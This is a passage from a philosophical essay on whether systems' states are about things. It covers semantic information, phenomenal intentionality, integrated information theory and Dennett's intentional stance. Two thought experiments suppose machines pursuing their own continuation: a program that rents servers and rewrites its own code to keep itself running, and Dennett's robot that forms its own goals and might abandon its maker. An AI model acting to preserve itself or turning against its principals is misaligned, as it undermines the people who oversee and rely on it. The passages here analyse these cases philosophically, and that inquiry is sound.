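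Unlike mutual information, semantic information need not be the same in both directions, because it depends on which system's survival is considered. A bacterium can have semantic information about the surrounding water even if the water has none about the bacterium.

### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) models an agent that has to find its food, unlike the agent with five sites, which starts with information about where the food is. The agent moves across a flat surface at a constant speed, burns fuel at a constant rate, and dies when its tank is empty. It detects food within a distance R, turns towards it, and collects it once within a smaller distance r. Viability in this model is the agent's expected lifetime.

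The team added noise, η, to the direction the agent's sensor gives. At η = 0 the direction is perfect, and at η = 1 it is random. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits of information about direction. The team simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 levels of noise. Lifetimes barely changed until the noise reached a critical level, and then fell sharply.

The reason is geometrical. If the agent sets off at a slightly wrong angle, it will still pass close enough to collect the food. Food at the edge of its range is the easiest to miss, and it can be sure of collecting even that only if its angle is off by no more than arcsin(r/R). The critical level of noise is therefore

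η_c = arcsin(r/R) / π

For an agent that can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it, the largest safe error is 30 degrees to either side, so η_c is 1/6 and the threshold is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The threshold doesn't depend on the agent's speed or on how fast it burns fuel. It also stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed how the agent wandered between meals, for instance to a random walk.

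They interpret the threshold as the information the agent actually needs, but their result doesn't strictly fit the original definition. A small error in direction makes the agent travel slightly further, which shortens its life slightly, so every additional bit of precision extends its life. If semantic information is the least that leaves viability *completely* unchanged, this simple agent would seem to need an infinite amount, because specifying a direction perfectly takes infinitely many bits. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which applies the measure to a model of bacteria swimming towards food, avoids the problem by measuring the least information at which viability does not fall significantly. That is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as significant.

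Other researchers have extended the measure beyond animals. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies it to a model planet, and *The Physics of Life* (2025) reviews work on networks and proposals for experiments with synthetic cells and chemical reactors. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses it to design a drug delivery system, defining viability as the probability that the system is in one of a chosen set of states. A drug delivery system isn't alive, so presumably what doctors want from it determines which states count as viable. The mathematics works equally well when the goal comes from outside the system, so it can't by itself establish that the outcome matters to the system itself.

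### Who decides what counts as surviving?

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it comes from within the system. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that in their own theory, the scientist studying the system chooses the viability function. Both descriptions are partly true. How long the forager lives depends only on the forager and its surroundings, but the researchers chose to measure its lifetime rather than, say, the distance it covers.

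Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend the choice by arguing that a viability function applies to any physical system, and that almost any other goal requires a system to keep existing. They also hope that the function can eventually be derived from a system's own dynamics. For now, their preferred function has some odd results, as they partly acknowledge. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose little viability. A frozen bacterium also has low entropy, but it does nothing to maintain itself.

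The choice of period matters just as much. A bird's memory of where it hid its food may save its life over a year but makes almost no difference over the next ten minutes, so by this measure the memory has almost no meaning over the shorter period. The result also depends on where we draw the boundary between system and environment. If we count the hidden food as part of the system, as we might count a camel's hump as part of the camel, the bird's memory no longer carries information about its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the period and boundary that give the most semantic information, which might even detect agents automatically. They leave open which of their several measures to maximise, and different measures might give different answers.

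Once the scientist has made the choices, nobody's opinion affects whether the birds die, so Lerchner would go too far in saying that the scientist is acting as a mapmaker here. But the theory was supposed to explain what information means for the system, and it instead gives an objective answer to a question that someone else has chosen.

Another difficulty would remain even with better choices. In Sowinski and colleagues' model, an agent that moves fast enough through a rich environment finds more fuel than it burns, even if it steers at random. It becomes practically immortal, and what its sensor detects no longer matters to its survival. Yet the sensor works just as it did when fuel was scarce. Similarly, if a neighbour starts feeding the bird every day, the bird's memory of its hidden food stops affecting whether it survives. It would be strange to conclude that the memory is no longer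 about the hidden food.

### Deadly truths and lucky mistakes

Kolchinsky and Wolpert think their measure allows for error. The value of information can be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away from it. They treat such cases as misrepresentation.

It is not clear that the mutant misrepresents anything. Its sensing is accurate, and the fault may lie in what it does with the result. Other cases separate harm from error more clearly. A Pacific salmon finds its way back to the river where it hatched, spawns there, and dies. Its information about the river is accurate but shortens its life. A firefighter who correctly believes that a child is inside a burning house may die because of that belief. Mistakes can also save lives, as when a traveller misreads the time of a flight and misses a plane that crashes. We could make the salmon's information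 valuable by counting a whole population as the system, or by measuring offspring instead of survival, but then the individual salmon's survival would no longer be what gives its information meaning.

Another part of the theory may provide a better account of error, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not put it to this use. They define a measure for a single combination of a system's state x and an environment's state y:

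log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

They calculate it after scrambling the correlations that make no difference to viability. Suppose the agent with five sites targets the right one 90% of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to target any of the four wrong ones. On one occasion it targets site 1 but the food is at site 5. This combination has a probability of 0.005, compared with 0.04 if targets and food were unrelated. The measure gives log₂(0.005/0.04) = −3 bits, and the negative value means that the agent's state was misleading about where the food was.

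Without the scrambling, the measure would register errors everywhere. In the café with 100 tables, a clean surface makes a spill less likely, so a clean table that did have coffee spilled on it would score about −1.6 bits. The requirement that the correlation affect survival excludes the table, because its continued existence doesn't depend on its surface matching its history of spills. In a theory of error, a stake in survival may be most useful for helping to select the correlations that could set a standard for the system, though it would not make a state true or false.

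A negative score still doesn't fully capture what "wrong" normally means. It indicates an improbable event, given how the agent's states and the food usually go together. If the agent's targets were wrong most of the time, a wrong target would no longer be improbable. But a beaver's splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms.

### Prime numbers and dead stars

An astronomer may know a great deal about a star that burned out long ago, even if this knowledge doesn't help her survive. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, this information is meaningless, like the 1,000 bits that had nothing to do with food. If she needs her salary to eat, some of this knowledge may indirectly keep her alive. But then the content of her thoughts would depend on whether she needs the salary, and they would be about the star even if she were rich.

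Thoughts about prime numbers create a deeper problem. Nobody can scramble the correlation between a mathematician's belief that 7 is prime and the fact that 7 is prime, because there are no circumstances in which 7 isn't prime. The fact has an entropy of 0, so nothing can have mutual information with it, and the measure gives 0 bits however much the mathematician's life depends on prime numbers. Any theory that explains aboutness through correlation alone has this limitation, whether or not it involves survival.

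*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) offers a more general measure of semantic information, in which a system's viability no longer has the primary role. Such a measure might include the astronomer's knowledge. But survival was what made the information matter to the system and not only to an observer, so something else would then have to make it matter to the system.

The enactive view fares better here because it can require a stake of thinkers rather than of each thought. The astronomer would be able to think about dead stars because she is a living being to whom things matter, even if this particular star makes no difference to whether she lives. This is also closer to what Haugeland had in mind. But the stake then no longer explains what any particular thought is about. A need for food might explain why an animal has representations at all, but something else, perhaps causes, functions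 or learning, would have to explain why one of them is about a star.

### A robot that must recharge

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition applies to any physical system, including a robot. Suppose the cleaning robot's flat has four rooms of 16 squares each, and the robot can see its charger from anywhere in the same room. If we measure viability by whether the robot is still running the next day, it needs to know only which room the charger is in. Of the 6 bits in its memory cells, 2 would then be semantic, an efficiency of one third.

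If we measure viability by entropy instead, the robot's information about the charger has almost no value. A bacterium that runs out of energy starts to fall apart, but the robot just stops where it is, and its parts stay in place for years. Losing the information would therefore hardly affect its entropy. The definition gives opposite results for the same robot, depending on which viability function we choose.

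On the enactive view, the robot has something like adaptivity without self-production. It monitors its battery and acts when the charge is low, but it makes none of its own parts. Getting its energy from food would not change this. Engineers in Bristol have built small robots that run on electricity from bacteria digesting dead flies. These robots get energy from flies, much as a frog does, but a frog also uses flies to build its own body.

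A program that had to keep itself running would be a harder case. It might rent its own server, earn the rent by selling translations, and disappear if it could not pay. Information about prices would help to keep it in existence, and it might move to new hardware, repair its own files and rewrite its own code. Bishop and Nasuto would object that other people still make the servers, but no organism makes everything it depends on either, and a newborn baby would soon die without other people. The program's ability to stop and start again doesn't separate it cleanly from living things, since some bacteria survive for years as inactive spores. If the program also monitored its own condition and acted on what it detected, it would be hard to deny that it had some kind of stake in its own survival without insisting that only metabolism counts, and the arguments for that are not strong.

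It is less clear that the stake would add anything to what the program's states were about. If someone else paid the program's rent forever, prices would no longer affect its survival, but its record of them would still be a record of prices. A stake seems better suited to explaining why information matters to a system than to explaining what the information is about or whether it is right.

The cleaning robot probably has no stake of its own, since its owner can undo any damage from a flat battery by recharging it. But plugging it permanently into the wall would remove any need to find the charger without changing what its six memory cells are about.

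## Does aboutness require consciousness?

A bacterium needs sugar to stay alive, but most people doubt that it experiences anything when it finds some. Some philosophers think that a bacterium without experience has no states that are about things in their own right, even though it needs sugar, because all original aboutness comes from conscious experience. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel describes experience as the source that words, paintings and traffic signs get their aboutness from. Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's also separate original from derived aboutness, but they trace the original kind to a relation between a state and its surroundings.

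Phenomenal intentionality is the aboutness that a state has because of what it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims about it:

- **Weak.** Some intentional states have phenomenal intentionality.
- **Moderate.** Every intentional state either has phenomenal intentionality or gets its aboutness at least partly from states that do.
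- **Strong.** Phenomenal intentionality is the only kind of intentionality there is.

The weak claim doesn't rule out aboutness in an unconscious machine, since it allows aboutness to have sources other than consciousness. Most defenders of phenomenal intentionality, including Searle, hold the moderate claim, while Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt hold the strong one. All three claims concern the intentional states that actually exist, so someone could accept the moderate claim and still think that a machine nobody has built yet might have aboutness of another kind.

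### A crooked picture

Suppose a woman sees a picture hanging crooked on a wall. Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask us to imagine her phenomenal duplicate, a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like hers. The duplicate might be a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying the signals that normally come from the eyes and ears. For either experience to be accurate, a crooked picture must be in front of whoever has it, so the woman's experience is accurate and the brain's is not. We have assumed only that their experiences are alike, so Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience by itself determines what would make it accurate.

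If consciousness is enough for aboutness, a conscious state can be wrong without a designer, an interpreter or a history of selection. Swampman, the copy of Davidson that lightning creates, could be wrong from his first moment about what was in front of him, provided he was conscious.

Horgan and Tienson extend the argument from perception to belief. The duplicate accepts what its experience presents, wonders what to cook for dinner, and can seem to itself to check the picture with a spirit level, so they think it shares most of the woman's beliefs. But her thoughts about Bill Clinton are about Clinton, while a duplicate on a distant copy of Earth would be thinking about a different man, and the brain in the vat about nobody. Loar (2003), in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, says that the thoughts of all three purport to refer. On this account, experience determines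 what something would have to be like to be the object of a thought, and the thinker's surroundings determine whether such a thing exists.

Kriegel concludes that thinking about Bigfoot is a way of thinking, not a relation to Bigfoot, because nobody can stand in a relation to something that doesn't exist. He suggests that this way of thinking consists in what it is like to have the thought. This view makes it easier to explain thoughts about things that don't exist.

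The argument relies heavily on intuitions about the duplicate. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, objects that these intuitions come from the theory they are supposed to support. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that nobody has shown that experience determines even perceptual beliefs, and that there is reason to doubt that it determines other thoughts. The argument seems strongest for perception, because it is hard to imagine having an experience exactly like seeing a crooked picture without anything seeming crooked.

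### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The other main argument starts from the difficulty, illustrated by the frog's detector, of giving a state a definite content. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts, still attached to one another. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth might therefore be unable to tell whether people's thoughts were about rabbits or about "undetached rabbit parts".

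Saul Kripke gives a similar case from arithmetic. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers less than 57 has given answers that fit both operations. When asked for 68 + 57, she should say 125 if she means plus and 5 if she means quus. What she would say doesn't settle which one she means, since people make mistakes and some numbers are too long for anyone to add.

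Yet people seem to know that they mean plus and are thinking about rabbits. Horgan and Tienson explain this by arguing that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tails. According to Woodward, Mendelovici's more basic objection to theories that rely on causal relations is that such relations can't by themselves make one thing be about another.

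This argument requires thoughts to have a feel of their own, beyond any words or pictures that accompany them. Horgan and Tienson offer the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same either way, but understanding them feels different on each reading. Critics reply that the difference may lie in mental images, perhaps of a long drive or a house full of guests. Wilson reported thinking that George Bush was president with images and sounds from a television speech, then thinking it again after a short break with nothing distinctive at all. Even Mendelovici thinks that the feel of most thoughts is too thin to supply all the content we ordinarily attribute to them.

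Kripke had already rejected the idea that a special experience could make someone mean plus. Even if a particular sensation accompanied every use of the plus sign, it wouldn't determine whether the right answer to 68 + 57 was 125 or 5. Defenders of the idea can reply that the experience of meaning plus is more than a sensation, because it presents addition and not quaddition. But this assumes that experience can have such definite content, which is what they needed to explain.

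The philosopher Adam Pautz has identified a further problem. If all the physical facts together leave it open whether someone is thinking about rabbits, and her experience settles it, then her experience must be something over and above the physical facts, which is a form of dualism. Anyone who thinks that physical facts determine experience must accept that they also determine the content of her thoughts. In that case the Martian has merely overlooked something, and the physical facts about a computer might determine contents too.

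### Beliefs in a sleeping brain

Most of what people believe is not in their minds at any given moment. Someone who is asleep can still believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Searle proposed his connection principle in 1990 to explain how. The principle says that a state can have original aboutness only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, sets out most of the steps, which we can condense as follows:

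1. Every state with original aboutness represents its object under some aspect, as when someone wants water but has never heard of H₂O.
2. No facts about behaviour or unconscious brain activity determine which aspect that is.
3. While a belief is unconscious, there is nothing to it but brain activity.
4. So an unconscious belief can have its aspect only because the brain activity is able to cause a conscious thought that has it.

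Searle used this argument against much of cognitive science. Linguists say that speakers unconsciously represent rules of grammar, but nobody can become conscious of these rules by introspection. If Searle is right, speakers have no such representations, only brain processes that produce grammatical speech.

Vision provides harder cases. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man, known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his field of vision, but when they made him guess, he could point to lights there and distinguish an X from an O. They called this blindsight. A woman known as D.F., with different brain damage, could not report the angle of a slot but turned a card to the right angle when she put it through. Some researchers think that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision that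 they are reluctant to call seeing. It is harder to attribute faint consciousness to the many steps by which everyone's brain turns patterns on the retina into the sight of a cup.

If D.F.'s hand turned the card to the wrong angle, we would naturally say that her visual system had the angle wrong. Anyone who thinks that all aboutness comes from experience has to account for this judgment or show that it is mistaken. *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness* (2022) describes the same conflict between that view and Freud's, which also relied on unconscious mental states.

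### Potential, derived or not really there

Searle answered that unconscious contents are potential. That suits the belief about the Eiffel Tower, but González-Castán objects that a seed can cause a tree and nobody calls the seed an unconscious tree. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, adds that being potentially conscious doesn't give a state an aspect the way being conscious does. Potential consciousness can also be a poor guide to what people believe. A man may sincerely think that women are as able as men, yet consistently treat them as less able. We would normally attribute an unconscious sexist belief to him because of what he does, whatever he is disposed to think consciously.

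In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore doubted that Searle's principle had a clear meaning. The principle requires that the unconscious state itself be capable of becoming conscious. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, she can often guess its first letter and the number of syllables, so she already has an unconscious state related to the word. When the word comes to her, that state may have become conscious, or a different state may have replaced it. Consciousness changes what a state does, and perhaps a state that did such different things would not be the same one. Fodor and Lepore also complained that Searle gave no reason why consciousness, rather than relative humidity, should be what makes a state about something.

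Kriegel separates Searle's claim about states from a weaker claim that avoids some of these problems, namely that only a *being* that could have conscious states can have intentional ones. D.F. meets this condition because she is conscious, even if her visual system's record of the slot is not. Fodor and Lepore found something like the weaker claim plausible, but pointed out that it doesn't conflict with cognitive science, because the creatures psychologists study are, as far as anyone knows, all conscious at least some of the time. For machines, though, it is the more important claim, because it would rule out intentional states in a computer that could never be conscious.

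We would still need to know how consciousness elsewhere in D.F. makes that state about the slot. One answer is that its content derives from its connections with her conscious states. That works well for beliefs, which constantly interact with conscious thoughts, but less well for a process that can guide her hand even when she can't report the slot's angle. Kriegel proposes instead that an unconscious state has whatever content would be assigned to it by an ideal interpreter, a perfectly rational being who knows all the other facts. The interpreter need only be possible. But such a being could presumably assign contents to a computer's states as well, so D.F.'s visual system and the computer would have the same borrowed kind of aboutness.

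Mendelovici denies that such states have real contents. She and Pitt say the same of the sleeper's belief, which they think is not about the Eiffel Tower until the sleeper consciously thinks of it. Mendelovici points out that this doesn't conflict with any experiment. Everyone agrees that D.F.'s brain responds to the slot's angle and uses it to guide her hand, and they disagree only about whether this is enough for aboutness. But this reply makes the strong claim less significant for machines. If a computer's states could do everything that the states in D.F.'s visual system do, and lacked only the label "intentional", it would be less obvious what the computer was missing apart from experience.

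A few philosophers, including Pitt and David Bourget, suggest that some of these states may be conscious without our being aware of it. This saves the theory but makes consciousness very hard to rule out anywhere, including in a computer.

None of these replies is absurd, but each requires denying something that seemed plainly true of minds. There is a fairly good case that experience is one source of aboutness, but the case that it is the only source is weaker, because it depends on redescribing many states that already seem to be about things.

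### Explaining experience by aboutness

Other philosophers reverse the order of explanation. On their view, called representationalism, a conscious state is one that represents something and meets some further condition, such as being available to guide reasoning. Dretske held such a view in the 1990s, which let him explain aboutness first, in terms of information and function, and then consciousness as a special case.

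Supporters of both views appeal to the same observation. When someone attends to her experience of a red pen, the redness seems to belong to the pen, not to the experience. Horgan and Tienson take this to show that experience is inherently about things. A representationalist can reply that the experience *consists in* representing a red pen. Two beings with exactly the same experiences would then share contents because sharing contents is part of what having the same experience is. Brie Gertler made a similar objection to another argument for phenomenal intentionality, pointing out that experience and aboutness would also occur together if aboutness automatically gave rise to experience.

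Representationalism also has difficulties. If colour experiences represent whatever they track, they should represent how surfaces reflect light. But red looks like a simple quality spread over the pen, not a way of reflecting light. Representationalists also have to say what further condition makes a representation conscious, since D.F.'s visual system apparently represents the slot without meeting that condition. If they can specify it, an unconscious machine could have states that are about things, and a machine with such states would need only to meet the further condition to be conscious. Alternatively, experience and aboutness may be the same thing in these cases, with neither explaining the other.

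### A system's information about itself

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT) as a theory of consciousness, but it is also a theory of meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, begin with Alice, who sees that the house is on fire and texts Bob. Shannon's theory can measure how efficiently the message travels, but not what the fire means to Alice. They write that "the feeling is the meaning", defining what the fire means to her as the content of her experience.

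IIT starts from properties that every experience is supposed to have. An experience exists, and it exists for the one who has it. It is also specific, unified and definite, and it has a structure, as when Alice sees flames on one part of a house. The theory then requires the physical basis of experience to have corresponding properties, defined in terms of cause and effect.

A network of three units shows why correlation is not enough. Unit X switches on or off at random, each with a probability of one half, and units A and B both copy its previous state:

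A ← X → B

A and B always match, so each carries 1 bit of information about the other. A researcher who sees that A is on knows that B is on. But if she switches A on herself, B will still be on only half the time at the next step, because B depends on X, not A. Neither A nor B has any effect within the network. If we rewired them so that each copied the other, switching A on would switch B on at the next step. The pair would then have causes and effects within itself, and cutting the connection in either direction would remove some of them.

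| | Shannon information | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers find it | By observing correlations | By changing units and observing the effects |
| What it concerns | A source and a target | A system's effects on itself |
| States | An average over possible states | The system's current state |
| Independent parts | Their information adds up | Together they have none as a single system |
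| Adding more units | Never reduces it | Can reduce it |
| Result | A number of bits | A structure of causes and effects |

To find what is conscious, the theory compares possible groups of units. For each group it calculates φₛ, which measures how much of the group's power over itself would be lost if it were split into parts. The theory calls a group a complex if its φₛ is higher than that of any group it overlaps with. The same calculation determines the size of the units, for example whether they are single neurons or clusters of neurons. An observer therefore doesn't choose where the system ends or how finely to divide it, which was the problem Ma and Kanai left partly open.

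The meaning of the complex's current state is its full structure of causes and effects. Some subsets of the complex's units have their own causes and effects within it, which Zaeemzadeh and Tononi call distinctions. Relations are the overlaps among these causes and effects. In Alice's brain, one part of this structure would be her seeing the house, and another part would be her seeing the fire. Φ, the amount of meaning, is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations.

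Zaeemzadeh and Tononi use the brain to separate this kind of meaning from information that only an observer can read. Circuits in the brainstem regulate our blood pressure, but we normally don't experience it. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, and researchers can read all sorts of information in it, yet people who lose it have much the same experiences as before. They compare such information to the time of day we can read from a tree's shadow, which is information for us but not for the tree.

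### Why the program makes no difference

According to IIT, conventional computers have the wrong physical organisation to form a large complex, so they contain at most tiny groups of transistors with trivial Φ. Software can't change this, because a new program alters the voltages but not how the transistors are wired together, and the theory assigns consciousness to the physical parts, not the program. On this view, a computer could simulate every neuron in Alice's brain and send Bob the same text, but the fire would mean nothing to it. Searle said that thinking depended on the brain's causal powers without saying which ones. IIT identifies them with physical organisation rather than living tissue, so artificial hardware with suitable connections could in principle have them too.

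In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under the then-current version of integrated information theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious and argued that we shouldn't rely on our intuitions about grids. He also pointed out that parts of the cortex are grid-like, which he thinks explains why we experience space. The theory could be right despite this surprising result, but anyone who rejects the conscious grid has equally good reason to doubt the theory's conclusion about computers.

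Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019. A network with feedback loops can have a lot of integrated information, but for any limited period, a network without loops can give the same outputs for the same inputs and have none. The two networks would give identical reports about their experiences. Since experiments on consciousness rely on reports and other behaviour, none could show that one network was conscious and the other was not. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi answer that we should test the theory on our own consciousness. If it correctly explains why dreamless sleep is unconscious and why losing the cerebellum changes so little, we can extend it to systems we can't judge by their behaviour. This is reasonable only if the theory does better on human brains than its rivals, some of which imply the opposite about computers.

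The evidence for IIT from brains is mixed so far. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of IIT and of a rival theory, published results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters. As IIT predicted, areas at the back of the cortex carried information about what people saw for as long as they saw it. But the consortium did not find the lasting synchrony between these areas that IIT also predicted. IIT's supporters can point to simpler measures inspired by the theory, which are very good at distinguishing conscious patients from unconscious ones, but these measures are not Φ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi concede that calculating the full structure is infeasible for a large system, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

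The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the supposedly self-evident properties of experience from which the theory starts are not self-evident, and that the rest are too uninformative to support it. Its defenders can reply that the physical requirements need not follow strictly from these properties if the requirements explain the facts about consciousness well, but the theory would then again depend on evidence from brains.

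Another problem with IIT as a theory of aboutness is that it may explain how a meaning can be present to a subject without explaining how that meaning can be right or wrong. IIT defines the meaning of Alice's state entirely by causes and effects within her brain at that moment, so a dream of a burning house could mean exactly what seeing one means, and it is unclear what would make the dream false. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that intrinsic meanings largely refer to things in the environment because evolution, development and learning have adapted the brain to it. Teleosemantics relies on a similar history, but in IIT that history only helps to explain how the structure of causes and effects arose.

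### Conscious and unconscious machines

If all original aboutness comes from experience, a digital system must be conscious to have it. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can disagree about whether a digital system can be conscious. A functionalist, who thinks the right organisation is enough for consciousness, could accept phenomenal intentionality and conclude that a suitable program would have thoughts of its own. Lerchner, who holds that concepts come from experience and that computation cannot produce experience, would reject this conclusion. Supporters of IIT would also reject it for any conventional computer.

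Consciousness alone would not settle what a machine's *words* were about. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without understanding them. Krzanowski concludes that a conscious language model might not mean anything by what it wrote. This is a reasonable caution about the model's sentences, but it doesn't refute Horgan and Tienson, because the copier's experience is still about the shapes on the page. A conscious chatbot might likewise be aware of patterns in text without thinking of Paris.

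If aboutness does not require experience, an unconscious digital system could have it through learning or selection. Its states might be about things, guide its behavior, and be wrong by the system's own standard, as the states in D.F.'s visual system seem to do. Whether the system was conscious would then matter for other reasons, such as whether it could suffer.

The cleaning robot almost certainly has no experience. If all original aboutness comes from experience, its six memory cells are about the charger only in a borrowed sense, even if the robot learned to use them by trial and error. If original aboutness can arise without experience, the cells could be about the charger in their own right, although the robot would never consciously experience the charger's position.

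## Is there a fact about original intentionality beyond useful interpretation?

Searle, Dretske and Fodor disagreed about where human thoughts get their intentionality, but all three believed that it is original, meaning that it does not come from a maker or a reader. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed with all of them. He thought that people have beliefs in the same sense that a good enough robot would, and that there is no fact about what either is thinking beyond the interpretation that best predicts what it does.

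### Three ways to predict

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and an object's material make-up. The design stance assumes that an object will behave as designed, so someone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act sensibly on both. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer not to take her knight because the computer would then lose a rook.

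For Dennett, any system is a believer in the full sense if we can predict its behavior reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance. Its beliefs are whichever ones we attribute to it under the most predictive interpretation.

Dennett doesn't count everything we can interpret as having beliefs as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but he excludes it because the interpretation predicts nothing we didn't already know. A thermostat comes closer to being a believer. We can say it believes the room is cold, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its states to heat. If engineers gave it a camera that recognised shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, it would suit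 fewer and fewer other jobs. Eventually only one interpretation would be reasonable in practice, though others would always be possible in principle.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's case against original intentionality begins with an American drinks machine. It goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and we call these cases mistakes only because its makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Then someone ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines responded to both coins in the same way. If a Panamanian drinks company chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means "quarter-balboa" and a US quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

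Dennett thought that whether the first quarter-balboa is a correct detection or a mistake depends on whether anyone had selected the machine for its new job. If it arrived by accident, its first Q in Panama would mean nothing. Few people find this troubling, because the machine is an artefact. When Dennett first raised the example, Fodor called it irrelevant, saying that Searle was right about artefacts.

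Dennett thought the same was true of people. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes. The gas has always been methane, but nothing the people have said or done distinguishes methane from other gaseous hydrocarbons. A visitor shows them some acetylene and they call it glug. Dennett thought there was no fact about whether they are right, whereas anyone who believes in original intentionality will probably think there is one, even if nobody can find out what it is.

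He may well be right about "glug", but the example supports only limited indeterminacy. "Glug" clearly doesn't mean marmalade, and people who know some chemistry can distinguish methane from acetylene in thought.

### A robot built to last until 2401

Dennett's other story is about a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, but the capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and she can't rely on her descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so she puts the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and deal with other people's robots, which compete for the same supplies and may offer alliances. Because she is asleep, it must form its own intermediate goals, some of which could take a century. Another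 robot might persuade it to abandon her.

If artefacts can have only derived aboutness, then anything in this robot that resembles a thought or plan has only derived aboutness. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms, including us, in a similar way, as survival machines that exist because they preserve the genes inside them. People can pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot can abandon its maker. Dennett concluded that if the robot's aboutness derives from its maker, ours derives from natural selection.

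Dennett argued that natural selection can be the source of reasons even though it has no thoughts. We have hearts for a reason, for example, although nobody ever had that reason in mind. Because no designer specified what our organs are for, Dennett held that when two accounts of a function fit the evidence equally well, neither is the true one. If a thought's meaning depends on functions, that meaning will be just as indefinite.

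The parallel is good, but "derived" does not mean quite the same thing in both halves. The robot's intentionality comes from a person's thoughts. If human intentionality comes from a process without thoughts, it isn't borrowed from anything that has intentionality, so it is original by the usual definition. Dennett would answer that natural selection has intentionality as real as ours. But that answer depends on his view that having intentionality is only a matter of interpretation, which the story was supposed to support. Still, like the case of the pigeon breeder, the story makes it hard to see why having a maker should set the robot apart from us. Someone who accepts this could conclude either that neither we nor the robot have original intentionality, or that both do.

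### What Searle, Dretske and Fodor replied

Searle distinguished derived aboutness, which a written sentence has, from what he called "as-if" aboutness. A lawn described as thirsty has no thirst at all, original or derived. Searle thought that natural selection had purposes only in this as-if sense. He also argued that anyone who ignores the difference will have to attribute minds to everything, because we can describe even water as trying to find the quickest way downhill. Dennett's treatment of the lectern answers the water example, since describing water as trying doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from gravity. But it doesn't exclude the robot, whose behavior we might have no other practical way to predict. Searle therefore needs a separate reason for classing the robot with the lawn, and the one he gives is that the robot lacks the causal powers of a brain.

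Dretske's reply was more favourable to machines. He told Dennett that people could build an artefact that acquired original aboutness, but not one that had it from the start. Once the robot had learned from its own successes and failures, its states could have functions that nobody had assigned. Dennett answered that if learning can do this within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do it over many. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to do so or knowing why. This removes its competitors for food, and Dennett thought the behaviour had that meaning for the cuckoo even so. He suspected Dretske of confusing what a state means to an animal with whether the animal can recognise that meaning. The phrase "for the system" can cause the same confusion, but none of its first three readings requires a system to know what its states mean.

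Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes this as the view that a clean process runs inside the head, partly hidden by errors and interference from people who see only the behaviour. If Fodor is right, examining the brain could in principle settle what someone believes when her behaviour can't. Dennett replied that order in behaviour need not come from a matching order inside. Many small processes can produce it together, just as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles without containing a statement of them.

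Which view is right may vary from system to system. Researchers looking inside Othello-GPT found the kind of structure Fodor expected, but this did not settle whether the model's record was about a board or about lists of moves. Inner structure therefore does not necessarily determine what a system's record is about.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

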